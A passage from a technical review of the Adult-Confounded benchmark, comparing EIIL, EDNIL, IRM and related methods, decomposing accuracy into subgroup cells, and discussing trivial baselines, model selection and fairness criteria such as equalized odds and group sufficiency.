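Each combination of settings produces its own inference model, so each is scored on its own split of the validation data. Suppose one combination splits the data by income label. On data with the 2022 training rates, predicting from sex alone is right for about 95% of high earners and 82% of low earners, so a model that does this would score 82% in its worst "environment". That could be higher than a good EDNIL model's score, even though predicting from sex alone is right for only 10% of the reversed test set. Huang and colleagues did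 not include $\beta = 0$ in their search, which rules out the most obvious cause of this failure, but anyone using this selection rule should also check that the inferred environments have similar shares of high earners.

The scores are noisy as well. A tenth of the training data is about 3,260 rows, and only about 330 of them break the planted correlation. At 78% accuracy, the standard error for a group of that size is about 2.3 points, so the rule cannot reliably distinguish settings that differ by a point or two. If the team held back the data after resampling, copied records would make the scores even less reliable.

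The published description of this rule relies on EDNIL's inference model and gives no separate rule for EIIL or KerHRM. If Huang and colleagues chose EIIL's settings by ordinary validation accuracy, EIIL was at a disadvantage. Their Waterbirds experiment shows how this can happen. EIIL scored 95.8% on validation with a reference model trained for 500 steps and 94.7% with one trained for 100 steps, but the two differed greatly at test. Huang and colleagues warn that a user relying on the validation score could make the worse choice. Mishra and Liu also caution that tuning on validation data may take a model further from the true relation.

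### Why EIIL scored 78.8% and then 70.2%

The planted correlation was weaker in 2022, which is the most obvious possible explanation. A weaker correlation also makes the reversal at test milder, but the different test rates explain very little. The 2021 model's published scores imply that it would have reached about 78.4% on a test set with the 2022 reversed rates.

Averaging each method's scores on data with the planted correlation and data with the correlation reversed gives a more revealing comparison. The average gives equal weight to people who fit the correlation and people who break it, so it should equal accuracy on balanced data. The two agree to within 0.3 points in every row of the 2022 table. The 2021 paper has no balanced test set and no test set with the planted correlation. The training score can replace the latter, but it may overstate the accuracy of a model that has memorized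 its training data.

| Method | With planted correlation | Reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL, 2021 | 69.7 | 78.8 | 74.3 |
| EIIL, 2021 ablation run | 68.7 | 79.8 | 74.3 |
| EIIL without the penalty, 2021 | 78.6 | 69.2 | 73.9 |
| EIIL, 2022 | 76.2 | 70.2 | 73.2 |
| EDNIL, 2022 | 80.7 | 77.5 | 79.1 |

By this measure, EIIL did about equally well in both papers. The 2021 model's predictions went against the planted correlation, while the 2022 model's followed it slightly. Choosing settings on the reversed test set favors models that predict against the correlation, and choosing them on data that contain the correlation does not. The difference in tuning is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the 8.6-point gap.

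The same table changes the meaning of the 2021 ablation. Adding the penalty raised the reversed score by more than ten points but the average by only 0.4. The penalty seems to have moved the classifier's errors from people who break the planted correlation to people who fit it, rather than making the classifier more accurate overall. Mishra and Liu's result on their digit images is compatible with this. An ordinary model trained with equal total weight on each inferred environment, and no invariance penalty, matched IRM.

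Huang and colleagues instead attribute EIIL's weaker result to its reference model, because ERM is not guaranteed to be purely biased. Their ERM scores support this, since they imply that ERM correctly classified about 99% of the people who fit the planted correlation and 34% of those who broke it. If EIIL split people by whether that model classified them correctly, about a third of those who broke the correlation would end up in the same environment as nearly everyone who fit it. In the 2021 data, a reference model like the one trained on random environments would have misplaced only about 12%.

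The Colored MNIST results support the same conclusion. EIIL reached 68.4% on the reversed test set in 2021 and 63.1% in 2022, although the later version has less label noise and so should be easier. Less noise also makes shape more predictive relative to colour, which makes the reference model less biased towards colour. Creager and colleagues did not tune on test data for that experiment, so tuning cannot account for the whole difference. For Adult, the network and the optimizer also changed between the papers. Neither team ran EIIL on one version of the data with its settings chosen in both ways, which would separate these causes.

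#### Ranking EIIL and EDNIL

EDNIL beats EIIL by about five points on the average, whichever paper's EIIL result one uses. Comparing only the headline reversed scores across papers would wrongly put EIIL ahead, at 78.8% to EDNIL's 77.5%. A lean in either direction cannot produce the five-point gap, but more careful tuning of EDNIL could account for part of it, so the size of EDNIL's advantage is uncertain.

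A new comparison should give every method the same number of tries and report two results for each: one with settings chosen on held-back training data, and one with settings chosen using group labels. For the second result, the validation records can be weighted so that half of each subgroup has a high income. This uses group labels, which EIIL and EDNIL are supposed to work without, but it does not reward models for predicting against the planted correlation. Anyone who wants to tune on reversed data should first split the people in the test file into two parts, tune on one, and report scores from the other.

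### Few later results

Very few papers appear to have reported scores on the planted reversal since 2022, so the two tables of results above contain most of the published evidence. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (Creager, 2023), a doctoral thesis by the dataset's first author, has a chapter on EIIL with results for Colored MNIST, Waterbirds and a set of online comments, but not for Adult-Confounded.

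Some later papers use the same four subgroups for a different task, and their scores are easy to confuse with these. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) trains models on two thirds of the Black men and non-Black women and tests them on the remaining people in all four subgroups. It leaves sex and race out of the encoded features and does not plant or reverse any correlation. EIIL's accuracy is 77.3% on average and 74.0% in the worst case, and the best method reaches 84.4% and 82.0%.

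These numbers are not comparable with the 78.8% and 70.2% above. High incomes are rare in the original data, so predicting low income for everyone would be about 84% accurate with each subgroup weighted equally. The same prediction would be about 65% accurate on the 2021 reversed test set.

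## Reading accuracy on matched, balanced and reversed test sets

In the 2021 experiments, EIIL correctly classified 69.7% of the training records and 78.8% of the reversed test set, although classifiers usually do worse on new data than on their training data. Interpreting such a score requires splitting it by subgroup and income.

### Accuracy as a sum over eight cells

Let $a_{g,1}$ be the share of high-income people in subgroup $g$ that a model classifies correctly, and $a_{g,0}$ the same share for low-income people. If the subgroup makes up a share $\pi_g$ of the test set and has a target rate of high income $q_g$, then overall accuracy is

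$$A = \sum_g \pi_g \big[\, q_g\, a_{g,1} + (1-q_g)\, a_{g,0} \,\big]$$

Resampling changes only the target rates $q_g$, so the eight cell accuracies stay the same apart from sampling variation. A researcher can therefore measure them once on the original test file and use the formula to calculate the model's expected accuracy on every test set in this family.

The formula also reveals which people determine a score. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* lists exact counts by sex, race and income for the 45,222 complete records. With those subgroup sizes and the 2022 target rates, the cells have these weights in the total:

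| Cell | Matched | Balanced | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Black men, high | 56.5% | 31.4% | 6.3% |
| Non-Black men, low | 6.3% | 31.4% | 56.5% |
| Non-Black women, high | 2.8% | 13.9% | 25.1% |
| Non-Black women, low | 25.1% | 13.9% | 2.8% |
| Black men, high | 4.3% | 2.4% | 0.5% |
| Black men, low | 0.5% | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| Black women, high | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| Black women, low | 4.1% | 2.3% | 0.5% |

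The cells for low-income non-Black men and high-income non-Black women account for more than four fifths of the reversed score. The four cells of Black people account for about 9% of every score, so a model could misclassify every high-income Black woman and lose only about four points on the reversed test set.

### The balanced score is the midpoint

The comparison of EIIL's results across the two papers used the average of matched and reversed accuracy as a stand-in for balanced accuracy. This works because, in the 2022 version, each subgroup's rate in the reversed set is one minus its rate in the matched set. Adding the two accuracies makes $q_g$ drop out:

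$$\frac{A_{\text{matched}} + A_{\text{reversed}}}{2} = \sum_g \pi_g\, \frac{a_{g,1} + a_{g,0}}{2} = A_{\text{balanced}}$$

This holds however a model was trained, and the scores that Huang and colleagues report fit it closely. For ERM, the midpoint is 66.55% and the balanced score is 66.8%. For EDNIL, both are 79.1%, and for IRM with oracle environments, they are 79.35% and 79.3%. The differences are about what random sampling of rows would produce.

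Their Colored MNIST results follow the same rule, because the three test sets also differ only in how often colour agrees with the label. ERM scores 88.4% when colour agrees 90% of the time and 21.7% when it agrees 10% of the time. At 50% agreement it scores 55.0%, close to the midpoint of 55.05%.

The balanced test set therefore adds no information about a method once the other two scores are known, but it is still useful for catching mistakes. A gap of a point or more between the balanced score and the one implied by the other two would suggest that the test sets contain different people, or that the researchers picked a different version of the model for each set.

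KerHRM's standard deviations over ten runs are 3.9 points on the matched set, 4.0 on the balanced set and 9.3 on the reversed set. Together with the identity, these figures imply a correlation of about −0.5 between its matched and reversed scores across runs. Runs that did better on the matched set tended to do worse on the reversed set, as one would expect if some of them had relied on the planted correlation.

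### Two numbers behind each pair of scores

Both published versions plant the correlation equally strongly in all four subgroups, which allows a further simplification. Let $F$ be a model's accuracy on people who fit the planted correlation (high-income men and low-income women) and $B$ its accuracy on people who break it, with each subgroup counted by its size. If a share $s$ of every subgroup fits the correlation, then

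$$A(s) = s\,F + (1-s)\,B$$

The matched and reversed scores give two equations that determine $F$ and $B$. For the 2021 rows, training accuracy again substitutes for the missing matched score.

| Method | People who fit the correlation ($F$) | People who break it ($B$) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, 2021 | 97% | 27% |
| IRM on random environments, 2021 | 100% | 12% |
| ARL, 2021 | 73% | 61% |
| EIIL, 2021 | 69% | 79% |
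| ERM, 2022 | 99% | 34% |
| EIIL, 2022 | 77% | 69% |
| EDNIL, 2022 | 81% | 77% |
| IRM, oracle environments, 2022 | 80% | 79% |

Accuracy is linear in $s$, so these two numbers also determine accuracy at untested correlation strengths. For example, ERM and EDNIL would be equally accurate on a test set in which about 71% of people fit the correlation. ERM would be more accurate above that percentage, and EDNIL below it.

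*Beyond Static Evaluations* (2023) recommends testing methods across a broader range of shift degrees, because a method that beats ERM under one type of shift often does badly under another. In this family of test sets, testing more degrees of the same reversal would add no information, because the scores fall on a line that two of them already determine. A new kind of shift would be more informative. If the target rates differ by race within each sex, $F$ and $B$ are no longer enough to predict the score, and all eight cells are needed. If the people within the cells change, as they would in a later census, even the eight cells are not enough.

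### What trivial rules score

An accuracy of 60% on a test set with unequal classes should be compared with the scores of simple rules, not with chance. Most people in the reversed test set have low incomes, so predicting "low income" for every record does quite well. The table gives the expected scores of four rules that use only the sex column or no column at all.

| Rule | 2021 training | 2021 reversed | 2022 matched | 2022 balanced | 2022 reversed |
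|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income for everyone | 35% | 65% | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| High income for everyone | 65% | 35% | 64% | 50% | 36% |
| High for men, low for women | 94% | 6% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Low for men, high for women | 6% | 94% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Dropping incomplete records changes the scores in the first two rows by about half a point, because it raises the share of men from 66.8% to 67.5%. In the full data, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* counts 32,650 men and 16,192 women.

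ARL scored 61.3% on the 2021 reversed test set, below the 65% from answering "low income" every time. In training, ARL scored 72.1%, while the same constant answer gets 35%. ARL therefore does better on average across the two sets, with about 67% against 50%, but a reader could not tell from the reversed score alone that it was any better than a constant answer. In the 2022 results, EIIL's 70.2% and KerHRM's 67.9% on the reversed test set are both above the same baseline.

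Like the rule above it, the rule in the last row of the table predicts income from sex alone, but it reverses the pattern in the training data. It scores 94% on the 2021 test set, and no published method comes close. A rising score on the reversed set is therefore a good sign only up to a point. Beyond that, the extra accuracy must come from sex, the unequal share of low incomes, or both.

These rules all score exactly 50% on the balanced set. A rule that gives everyone in a subgroup the same answer is right for one income class and wrong for the other, so $a_{g,1} + a_{g,0} = 1$. The same is true of a rule that answers at random with a different probability for each subgroup. To score above 50%, a model has to distinguish high earners from low earners within at least one subgroup. The balanced score, or the midpoint that replaces it, is therefore a better main figure to report than the reversed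 score.

### Why EIIL does better at test than in training

EIIL's 2021 model correctly classified 69% of the people who fit the planted correlation and 79% of those who broke it. One explanation is that it overcorrected by using sex, or columns that stand in for sex, in the reverse direction. The other is that it was biased toward predicting "low income" regardless of sex. Low incomes make up 35% of the training data but 65% of the reversed test set, so such a bias lowers accuracy on the training data and raises it on the test set.

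The published scores fix how large such a lean would have to be. Suppose the model treats all subgroups alike, with a true-positive rate $t$ (its accuracy on high earners) and a true-negative rate $n$ (its accuracy on low earners). Then

$$A_{\text{reversed}} - A_{\text{training}} = (p_{\text{training}} - p_{\text{reversed}})(n - t)$$

where $p$ is the overall share of high incomes. The left side is 0.091 and the difference in shares is about 0.30, so $n - t$ is about 0.31. Together with the average of the two scores, this implies that the model recognized 59% of high earners and 90% of low earners. In the separate run that Creager and colleagues used for their ablation, the scores were 68.7% and 79.8%, and the required gap is about 0.37.

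A gap of that size would not be strange in a model trained on the original data, where high incomes are rare, but it is less expected here. High incomes are the majority in the confounded training set, and EIIL weights its two environments equally, which should roughly balance the two classes within each sex, to the extent that the environments separate people who fit the correlation from those who break it. Overcorrection would require a smaller departure from equal treatment. It would be enough for the model to be 10 points more accurate on low-income men than on high-income men, and on high-income women than on low-income women.

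Neither argument is conclusive, and a mixture of the two explanations would fit the scores equally well. The team's tuning on the reversed test set does not help distinguish them, because it favors both kinds of lean.

Creager and colleagues interpret the robust test score as suggesting that EIIL "does not rely on subgroup membership". That could be true if the general lean explains the score, but it is false if overcorrection does. Accuracy on the unaltered test file would help to distinguish the two explanations, because a model with the overcorrected cell accuracies above would score about 74% there and one with the general lean about 82%. EIIL's accuracy in each cell would show directly which explanation is right, and it can be computed without extra training.

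#### Equal scores can hide reliance on sex

The two kinds of lean can also cancel. Write $L_m$ for a model's accuracy on low-income men minus its accuracy on high-income men, $L_w$ for the same difference among women, and $m$ for the share of men. Then

$$B - F = m\,L_m - (1-m)\,L_w$$

With two thirds men, the right side is zero whenever $L_w$ is twice $L_m$. Take a hypothetical model with these accuracies:

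| | High income | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 72% | 87% |
| Women | 64% | 94% |

The model scores 79.3% on the matched, balanced and reversed sets. Yet it recognizes a smaller share of high-income women than of high-income men, and it mistakes low-income men for high earners about twice as often as low-income women. Equal accuracy on the three sets therefore doesn't show that a model's predictions are invariant to sex.

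The number is close to the actual results for IRM with oracle environments, which were 79.9%, 79.3% and 78.8%. Those scores neither show that the oracle model has this flaw nor rule it out. Huang and colleagues describe EDNIL as having the most invariant performance across test distributions among the methods that work without environment labels. This is right for total accuracy, but it is weaker evidence that the model treats men and women alike.

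#### What cell results reveal on Waterbirds

For Waterbirds, the same paper does report accuracy for every combination of bird and background. ERM correctly classifies 99.4% of landbirds and 72.8% of waterbirds on land backgrounds, and 90.9% of landbirds and 91.4% of waterbirds on water backgrounds.

ERM is biased towards "landbird" by 26.6 points on land backgrounds and towards "waterbird" by 0.5 points on water backgrounds. These average to a 13-point bias towards "landbird" regardless of background. The effect of the background is half the distance between the two biases, or about 13.6 points.

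IRM with oracle environments reduces the general lean to about 7 points and the background effect to about 8. Both reductions therefore contribute to the improvement on the hardest cell, waterbirds on land, but only the reduction in the background effect is related to the spurious feature. The general lean may have shrunk because the oracle used balanced class weights on this dataset, which ERM may not have had. Four numbers per method were enough for this analysis, and eight would be enough for Adult.

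### The classifier that learned colour backwards

Creager and colleagues found complete overcorrection on Colored MNIST when they tested a method from *Learning from Failure* (2020).

The method trains two networks at once. The first is deliberately biased by training it with generalized cross-entropy loss, $(1-p^q)/q$, where $p$ is the network's probability for the true label. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this loss multiplies each image's influence on training by $p^q$. At the default $q = 0.7$, an image with $p = 0.9$ keeps 93% of its influence, while one with $p = 0.1$ keeps 20%. Training therefore favours images that the network already classifies well, which tend to be those whose colour matches the label. The second network gives more weight to the images that the first classifies poorly.

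With the default setting, the second network in Learning from Failure reached 90.0% accuracy on the reversed test set, compared with 68.4% for EIIL and 72.6% for a classifier that saw the images without colour. Ranking the methods by test accuracy alone would have put Learning from Failure first.

Its training accuracy was 15.0%. Colour agrees with the label in 85% of the training images and 10% of the test images, so the two scores together imply $F = 0$ and $B = 1$, meaning the network was wrong whenever colour matched the label and right whenever it did not. Creager and colleagues call it an "anti-color" classifier. The heavier weights on the mismatched images were large enough to reverse the correlation between colour and label that the second network was trained on.

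A second warning sign was the score of 90%, which had to come from colour because label noise limits a classifier that uses only shape to about 75%. Adult has no known limit of this kind, since nobody knows how well the columns other than sex could predict income on their own. An overcorrected model is therefore harder to spot from its test score on Adult.

When the same researchers set $q$ close to zero, which turns the biased network's loss into ordinary cross-entropy, the method scored 96.6% in training and 30.6% at test. No combination of colour and shape can predict more than about 85% of the training labels, so this network must have memorized many of the flipped labels. When a network has done this, its training accuracy is a poor substitute for a matched test score, and the values of $F$ and $B$ calculated from it are meaningless. The 2021 figures for Adult may have the same problem,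 though EIIL's training accuracy is too low to suggest much memorizing.

### Beyond the cell accuracies

Cell accuracies show how often a model errs in each cell, but not which columns cause the errors. *Bias Mitigation Framework for Intersectional Subgroups in Neural Networks* describes a simple additional test, which is to hide sex and race in the test records and see what changes. For an ordinary classifier on the original Adult data, hiding them lowered accuracy only from 81% to 80%. The gap in true-positive rate between the best-served and worst-served subgroups fell from 0.46 to 0.40, which shows more clearly that the classifier relied on those columns.

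Masking detects only direct use of the hidden columns, so proxies such as the relationship column may be one reason most of the gap remained. A tester using a confounded dataset would need to mask that column too, and the model may behave oddly on masked records because they can be unlike any it has seen.

AUC within each subgroup is another useful measure, and it doesn't depend on the cut-off between "high" and "low" predictions. For example, a model's AUC for Black women has the same expected value on the original, matched and reversed test sets, because it compares high earners only with low earners in the same subgroup. On the original data, one of the comparison methods in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* has AUCs ranging from 0.869 for White men to 0.933 for Black women. AUC over all subgroups together can change between test sets, because it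 also compares men with women, and the planted correlation changes the share of men and women among high earners.

Papers on image benchmarks have moved towards reporting accuracy separately for images that follow the bias and images that contradict it, as *BiasEdit* (2026) does. *BiasEdit* also describes an earlier practice of keeping whichever version of a model does best on the contradicting test images. That practice would have selected the anti-color classifier. *BiasEdit* instead recommends choosing models on less biased validation data.

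*Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports worst-group accuracy alongside overall accuracy and compares every method with a plain classifier on the same features. On UrbanCars, an image benchmark, most debiasing methods had lower worst-group accuracy than the plain classifier. On confounded Adult, each of the four trivial rules scores zero in at least one cell, so reporting worst-cell accuracy would reveal them all. This accuracy is noisy, however, when the worst cell is high-income Black women, the smallest cell in the test file.

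### What a paper should report

- accuracy in each of the eight cells, with the number of different people behind it
- matched and reversed accuracy, with the share of high incomes in each test set
- the scores of the constant answers, the sex-only rule and its opposite
- ERM's scores, with as much tuning as the other methods had
- AUC within each subgroup
- accuracy on the original, unaltered test file
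- the data used to choose settings, and the number of settings tried

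## What a good score says about fairness

Both teams behind Adult-Confounded draw conclusions about fairness from it. Creager and colleagues argue that EIIL improves a fairness criterion called group sufficiency. Huang and colleagues write that their results "can prevent discrimination against sensitive demographic subgroups" and that EDNIL could learn a fair predictor without knowing anyone's group. Huang's team measures only accuracy and names no fairness criterion, though they hope others will extend the work to more fairness criteria. The usual criteria conflict on data like these, so any conclusion about fairness depends on which criterion is meant.

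### Three fairness criteria

Write $g$ for a person's group, $y$ for the true label, $\hat{y}$ for the predicted label and $s$ for the score behind the prediction.

Demographic parity, also known as independence, requires the same share of positive predictions in every group:

$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid g) = P(\hat{y}=1)$$

Equalized odds, or separation, requires the same error rates in every group. Among people who really have high incomes, and separately among those who don't, the chance of a positive prediction must not depend on the group:

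$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y, g) = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid y)$$

Group sufficiency requires a given score to imply the same chance of a high income in every group:

$$P(y=1 \mid s, g) = P(y=1 \mid s)$$

A calibration curve shows the chance of a high income at each score. Group sufficiency means that every group has the same curve. Calibration within groups also requires the curve to match the score, so that in each group, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have high incomes.

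*Enhancing Fairness through Reweighting* (Zhao, Broelemann and colleagues, 2024) uses loans to explain how equalized odds and sufficiency differ. Equalized odds concerns how many of the people who would have repaid were refused a loan, while sufficiency concerns how many of the people who got a loan defaulted.

The resampling doesn't change a model's error rates within each cell, so equalized odds is the only one of the three criteria it doesn't affect. Demographic parity and sufficiency depend on the label rates, so a model can meet them on one test set and fail them on another.

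### An example with the 2021 rates

Suppose a classifier is right for 80% of the people in each of the eight cells. Its errors are then unrelated to sex or race, which is what the benchmark is meant to encourage.

In the 2021 training data, 940 of every 1,000 men have high incomes. The classifier labels 752 of them as high earners, along with 12 of the 60 low-income men. A high-income prediction for a man is therefore right 98% of the time (752 out of 764). Of every 1,000 women, 60 have high incomes. The classifier labels 48 of them as high earners, along with 188 low-income women, so a high-income prediction for a woman is right only 20% of the time (48 out of 236).

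The table compares this with a balanced test set and with the 2021 reversed set.

| | Training, men / women | Balanced, men / women | Reversed, men / women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to have a high income | 76% / 24% | 50% / 50% | 24% / 76% |
| High earners classified correctly | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% | 80% / 80% |
| Positive predictions that are right | 98% / 20% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 98% |

The classifier satisfies equalized odds everywhere, but demographic parity and sufficiency only on the balanced set. To repair sufficiency on the training data, a model has to treat men and women differently. Let $t_g$ be the share of high earners in group $g$ whom the model labels correctly, $f_g$ the share of low earners whom it labels wrongly, and $q_g$ the group's rate of high income. The odds that a positive prediction is right are

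$$\frac{P(y=1 \mid \hat{y}=1, g)}{P(y=0 \mid \hat{y}=1, g)} = \frac{t_g}{f_g} \times \frac{q_g}{1-q_g}$$

The last factor is 15.7 for men and 0.064 for women. For a positive prediction to be equally likely to be correct for both, $t_g/f_g$ would have to be about 245 times as high for women as for men. A model can apply such different standards only if it knows each person's sex or can infer it from other columns.

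The most direct repair is to combine the classifier's output with sex using Bayes' rule. Depending on that output, men get a score of 0.98 or 0.80, and women get 0.20 or 0.02. These scores satisfy sufficiency, one criterion of fairness, on the training data. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the model predicts a high income for every man and a low income for every woman, which is the behavior the benchmark was built to detect.

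### Why ordinary training favours sufficiency

The conflict is an extreme case of a known result. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, credit Chouldechova and, independently, Kleinberg and colleagues with showing that calibration within groups is incompatible with equal error rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction or equal label rates. Sufficiency also conflicts with demographic parity. If each score corresponds to the same rate of high income in both groups, and the scores have the same distribution in both, then the groups must have the same overall rate of high income, but in the data their rates differ.

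Liu and colleagues then show which side of the conflict ordinary training tends to take. They compare a model's expected loss $L(f)$ with $L^*$, the loss of the best possible score that uses both the features and the group. For squared loss, their bound is

$$\max(\text{calibration gap}, \text{sufficiency gap}) \le 4\sqrt{L(f) - L^*}$$

where each gap is the average distance from meeting the criterion. A model close to the lowest possible loss must therefore be close to sufficient, whether or not anyone asked for that. The guarantee for a single group weakens with the square root of its size. On Adult it is about 3.6 times looser for Black women than for non-Black men.

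Liu and colleagues tested the theory on the original Adult data by training a logistic regression on 80% of the records. The calibration curves for men and women were close, with overlapping confidence intervals in every tenth of the score range, even after they removed the sex column. More training data reduced the sufficiency gap, but the violation of equalized odds remained.

Removing the sex column would probably damage sufficiency more on confounded Adult. The relationship column still reveals the sex of husbands and wives, but an unmarried man and woman with otherwise identical records would get the same score even though their chances of a high income are very different.

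Creager and colleagues say that these theoretical results do not hold for neural networks, because the proofs assume a convex loss. This looks like a misreading. The proofs assume that the loss is convex as a function of the prediction, which is true of cross-entropy for any kind of model, and the theorem covers any score, however it was obtained. It remains unclear whether training a neural network gets close to the lowest possible loss.

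A model can also satisfy sufficiency and still predict poorly. Liu and colleagues point out that giving everyone the average outcome of their group satisfies it. On the 2021 training data, this rule gives every man a score of 0.94 and every woman a score of 0.06. It still satisfies sufficiency on the reversed test set, because everyone with the same score is the same sex and the planted rates do not differ by race. The scores there are badly wrong, but equally wrong for Black and non-Black people.

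### The evidence from calibration curves

Creager and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that EIIL improves group sufficiency. One is that EIIL's scores were well calibrated on the reversed test set as a whole, while ARL's were not. But scores can be well calibrated on the whole set and still differ greatly in calibration between groups. If the 80% classifier above reports 80% confidence in every answer, its positive predictions on the reversed set are right 68% of the time and its negative predictions 88% of the time. Its overall calibration is therefore moderately good, even though its positive predictions are right 20% of the time for men and 98% of the time for women.

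Good overall calibration on the reversed set is evidence against heavy reliance on the planted correlation, because a model that relied heavily on sex would make confident errors there. But this is evidence of robustness, and checking sufficiency, a fairness criterion, requires a separate calibration curve for each subgroup.

The other piece of evidence does use separate curves, but for the training data. ARL's curves differed noticeably between subgroups and EIIL's matched better, although Creager and colleagues note that some noise remained. On these data, however, a model that treats the sexes alike should have curves that are far apart. If its score has the same distribution for high earners of both sexes, and likewise for low earners, then at any given score the odds of a high income are 245 times as high for men as for women. Bringing the curves together requires the score to depend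 on sex, in the direction of the planted correlation.

If the curves match perfectly across subgroups, the score contains enough information to classify at least 94% of the training data correctly. Let $r(s)$ be the chance of a high income at score $s$, which is then the same for every subgroup. This chance averages 0.94 over men and 0.06 over women. Predicting "high" whenever $r(s)$ exceeds one half, and "low" otherwise, is right with probability $\max(r, 1-r)$ at each score, which averages at least 0.94 for either sex. Columns such as education and occupation cannot plausibly supply that much information, since good classifiers misclassify about one in seven of the original records. The rest would have to come from sex or its proxies.

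EIIL's training accuracy was about 70%, so its curves were probably far from a full match. Under either of the previous section's explanations for its scores, 98% or 99% of its positive predictions for men in training would be correct. For women, the figure would be about 27% if the model generally leans towards predicting "low income", and about 14% if it overcorrects for sex.

EIIL may still have come closer to sufficiency than ARL. But in the same appendix, Creager and colleagues also argue that EIIL does not rely on subgroup membership, and these two properties conflict on the training data. ARL is also a weak comparison because it reweights the data and ends up far from the lowest average loss. Creager and colleagues do not describe ERM's curves, which the theory suggests would match best, even though ERM does worst on the reversed test set.

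### Subgroups as environments

In their 2020 preprint, Creager and colleagues discuss a more direct way to achieve sufficiency, which is to run IRM with each demographic group as its own environment. IRM's condition then becomes group sufficiency, with the group $g$ replacing the environment $e$. They left testing this to future work.

Zhao and colleagues have since tried it on the original Adult data, with men and women as the two environments. They measured a sufficiency gap for yes-or-no predictions by taking the difference between the sexes in how often positive predictions are right, doing the same for negative predictions, and averaging the two. These are three of their results:

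| Method | Accuracy | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 83.1% | 0.160 |
| IRM, sexes as environments | 82.5% | 0.032 |
| Reweighting aimed at demographic parity | 82.0% | 0.230 |

IRM cut the gap by four fifths, while the method aimed at demographic parity widened it. IRM lost little or no accuracy. For comparison, the 80% classifier has a gap of 0.78 on the 2021 training data.

On confounded Adult, this choice of environments pushes a model toward using sex. A model that predicts from sex alone with 94% confidence has zero IRMv1 penalty, as does the 80% classifier with 80% confidence, because each model's confidence matches its accuracy in every subgroup. Summed over the four subgroups, the loss is 0.9 for the sex model and 2.0 for the 80% classifier, so the sex model has the lower IRMv1 objective at every value of $\lambda$. The sex model also satisfies the full IRM condition, which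 the 80% classifier does not.

Subgroup environments also fail both conditions that Huang and colleagues adopt for a useful partition. Once a person's sex and race are known, the subgroup adds no information about income, so the variant features never look unstable. It does add information when only education and occupation are known, so the features worth keeping look unstable.

The oracle environments and the two-way split by sex make the planted correlation look unstable instead. Across the two-way split, the 80% classifier's positive predictions are correct 89% and 66% of the time. That difference is much smaller than the one across the sexes, where they are correct 98% and 20% of the time.

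Subgroups are sensible environments for someone who will use the scores on people like those in the training data and needs a given score to mean the same for men and women, but they are a poor choice if the user expects the link between sex and income to reverse.

### Matching the test to the aim

Researchers use "fairness" to mean several goals, which partly explains the confusion. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three: making predictions or error rates equal between groups, getting the best performance for each group on data like the training data, and generalizing from biased training data to an unbiased test set. It examines methods that remove information about group membership from a model's internal representation of each record. Researchers developed these methods for the first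 goal but have often judged them by one of the other two, with mixed results.

Jones and colleagues prove, in an idealized setting, that a method for removing group information cannot be both effective and harmless if the test data have the same distribution as the training data. They call a method effective if it removes group information that empirical risk minimization (ERM) would have used, and harmless if it removes nothing relevant to the label at test time. In their setting, ERM uses group information only if it helps to predict the label. If the distribution stays the same, that information also helps at test time, so removing it does harm.

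The matched test set of Adult-Confounded is a test of this kind. ERM beats every invariant method on it, so reporting only this result would make it look as if invariant learning had failed. The balanced test set comes closest to measuring how well a model generalizes to unbiased data. It still doesn't meet the definition that Jones and colleagues use, which requires group information to add nothing once the task-related features are known, because hours and education depend on sex even among people with equal incomes. The reversed set is as biased as the training data, so a high score on it doesn't establish that a model would do well on unbiased data.

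Changing the distribution does not guarantee success either. Jones and colleagues trained 660 models on medical images, planting one of three biases in the training data and testing on the unaltered distribution. Removing group information helped the disadvantaged group when the bias affected how a disease looked in the images and when group membership was easy to detect. It helped little when the groups differed in how common the disease was, the bias that most closely matches confounded Adult.

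That comparison is limited because they planted the bias in only one group and did not reverse it at test time. Their main method also makes the representation independent of the group, which leads to demographic parity. On the 2021 training data, demographic parity would rule out the 80% classifier, which predicts high incomes for 76% of men and 24% of women. A variant that requires independence only among people with the same label corresponds to equalized odds and would allow that classifier. Equalized odds is therefore the most suitable of the three criteria for claiming that a model treats the sexes alike on confounded Adult, and the accuracies in the eight cells are enough to check it.

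### Unfair labels

A model could meet that standard and still be unfair. Creager and colleagues caution that unfairness that comes from how a task is defined or how its data are collected "may not be reversible by novel algorithmic developments". They cite Obermeyer and colleagues' study of an algorithm that health systems used to find patients who needed extra care. Among patients with the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. According to Zhao and colleagues, correcting this would have raised the percentage of Black patients receiving additional care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

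Zhao and colleagues treat the case as a failure of sufficiency, while Creager and colleagues treat it as a problem with the choice of target variable. The two readings are compatible because sufficiency failed when the researchers compared the scores with patients' actual health, and a check against the wrong target could have missed that failure.

No version of confounded Adult corrects for unfair pay, because resampling never changes a record's label. If an employer in 1994 paid a woman $45,000 for work that earned a man $55,000, her label is "low income" in the training data and in all the test sets. A perfect classifier would reproduce that label, score 100% on each test set, and satisfy both equalized odds and sufficiency. Whether it would be fair to use its predictions to set her salary or decide on her loan depends on what the label measures and what the decision is for.

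## Whether the planted correlation can be found without group labels

Huang and colleagues write that EDNIL "can perfectly identify variant features" on Adult-Confounded, and Creager and colleagues describe EIIL as discovering environments that capture hidden spurious correlations. Both methods learn to rely less on sex, although neither is given information about which column is unreliable. They may infer this from the data, or they may have a built-in assumption that happens to be right for this dataset.

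### Two processes, one dataset

Lin and colleagues prove that nobody can work it out from pooled data alone. Their example has a label $Y$ and two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each equal to 0 or 1. The pooled records look like this:

| Which features match the label | Share of records |
|---|---|
| Both | 63.75% |
| Only $X_2$ | 21.25% |
| Only $X_1$ | 11.25% |
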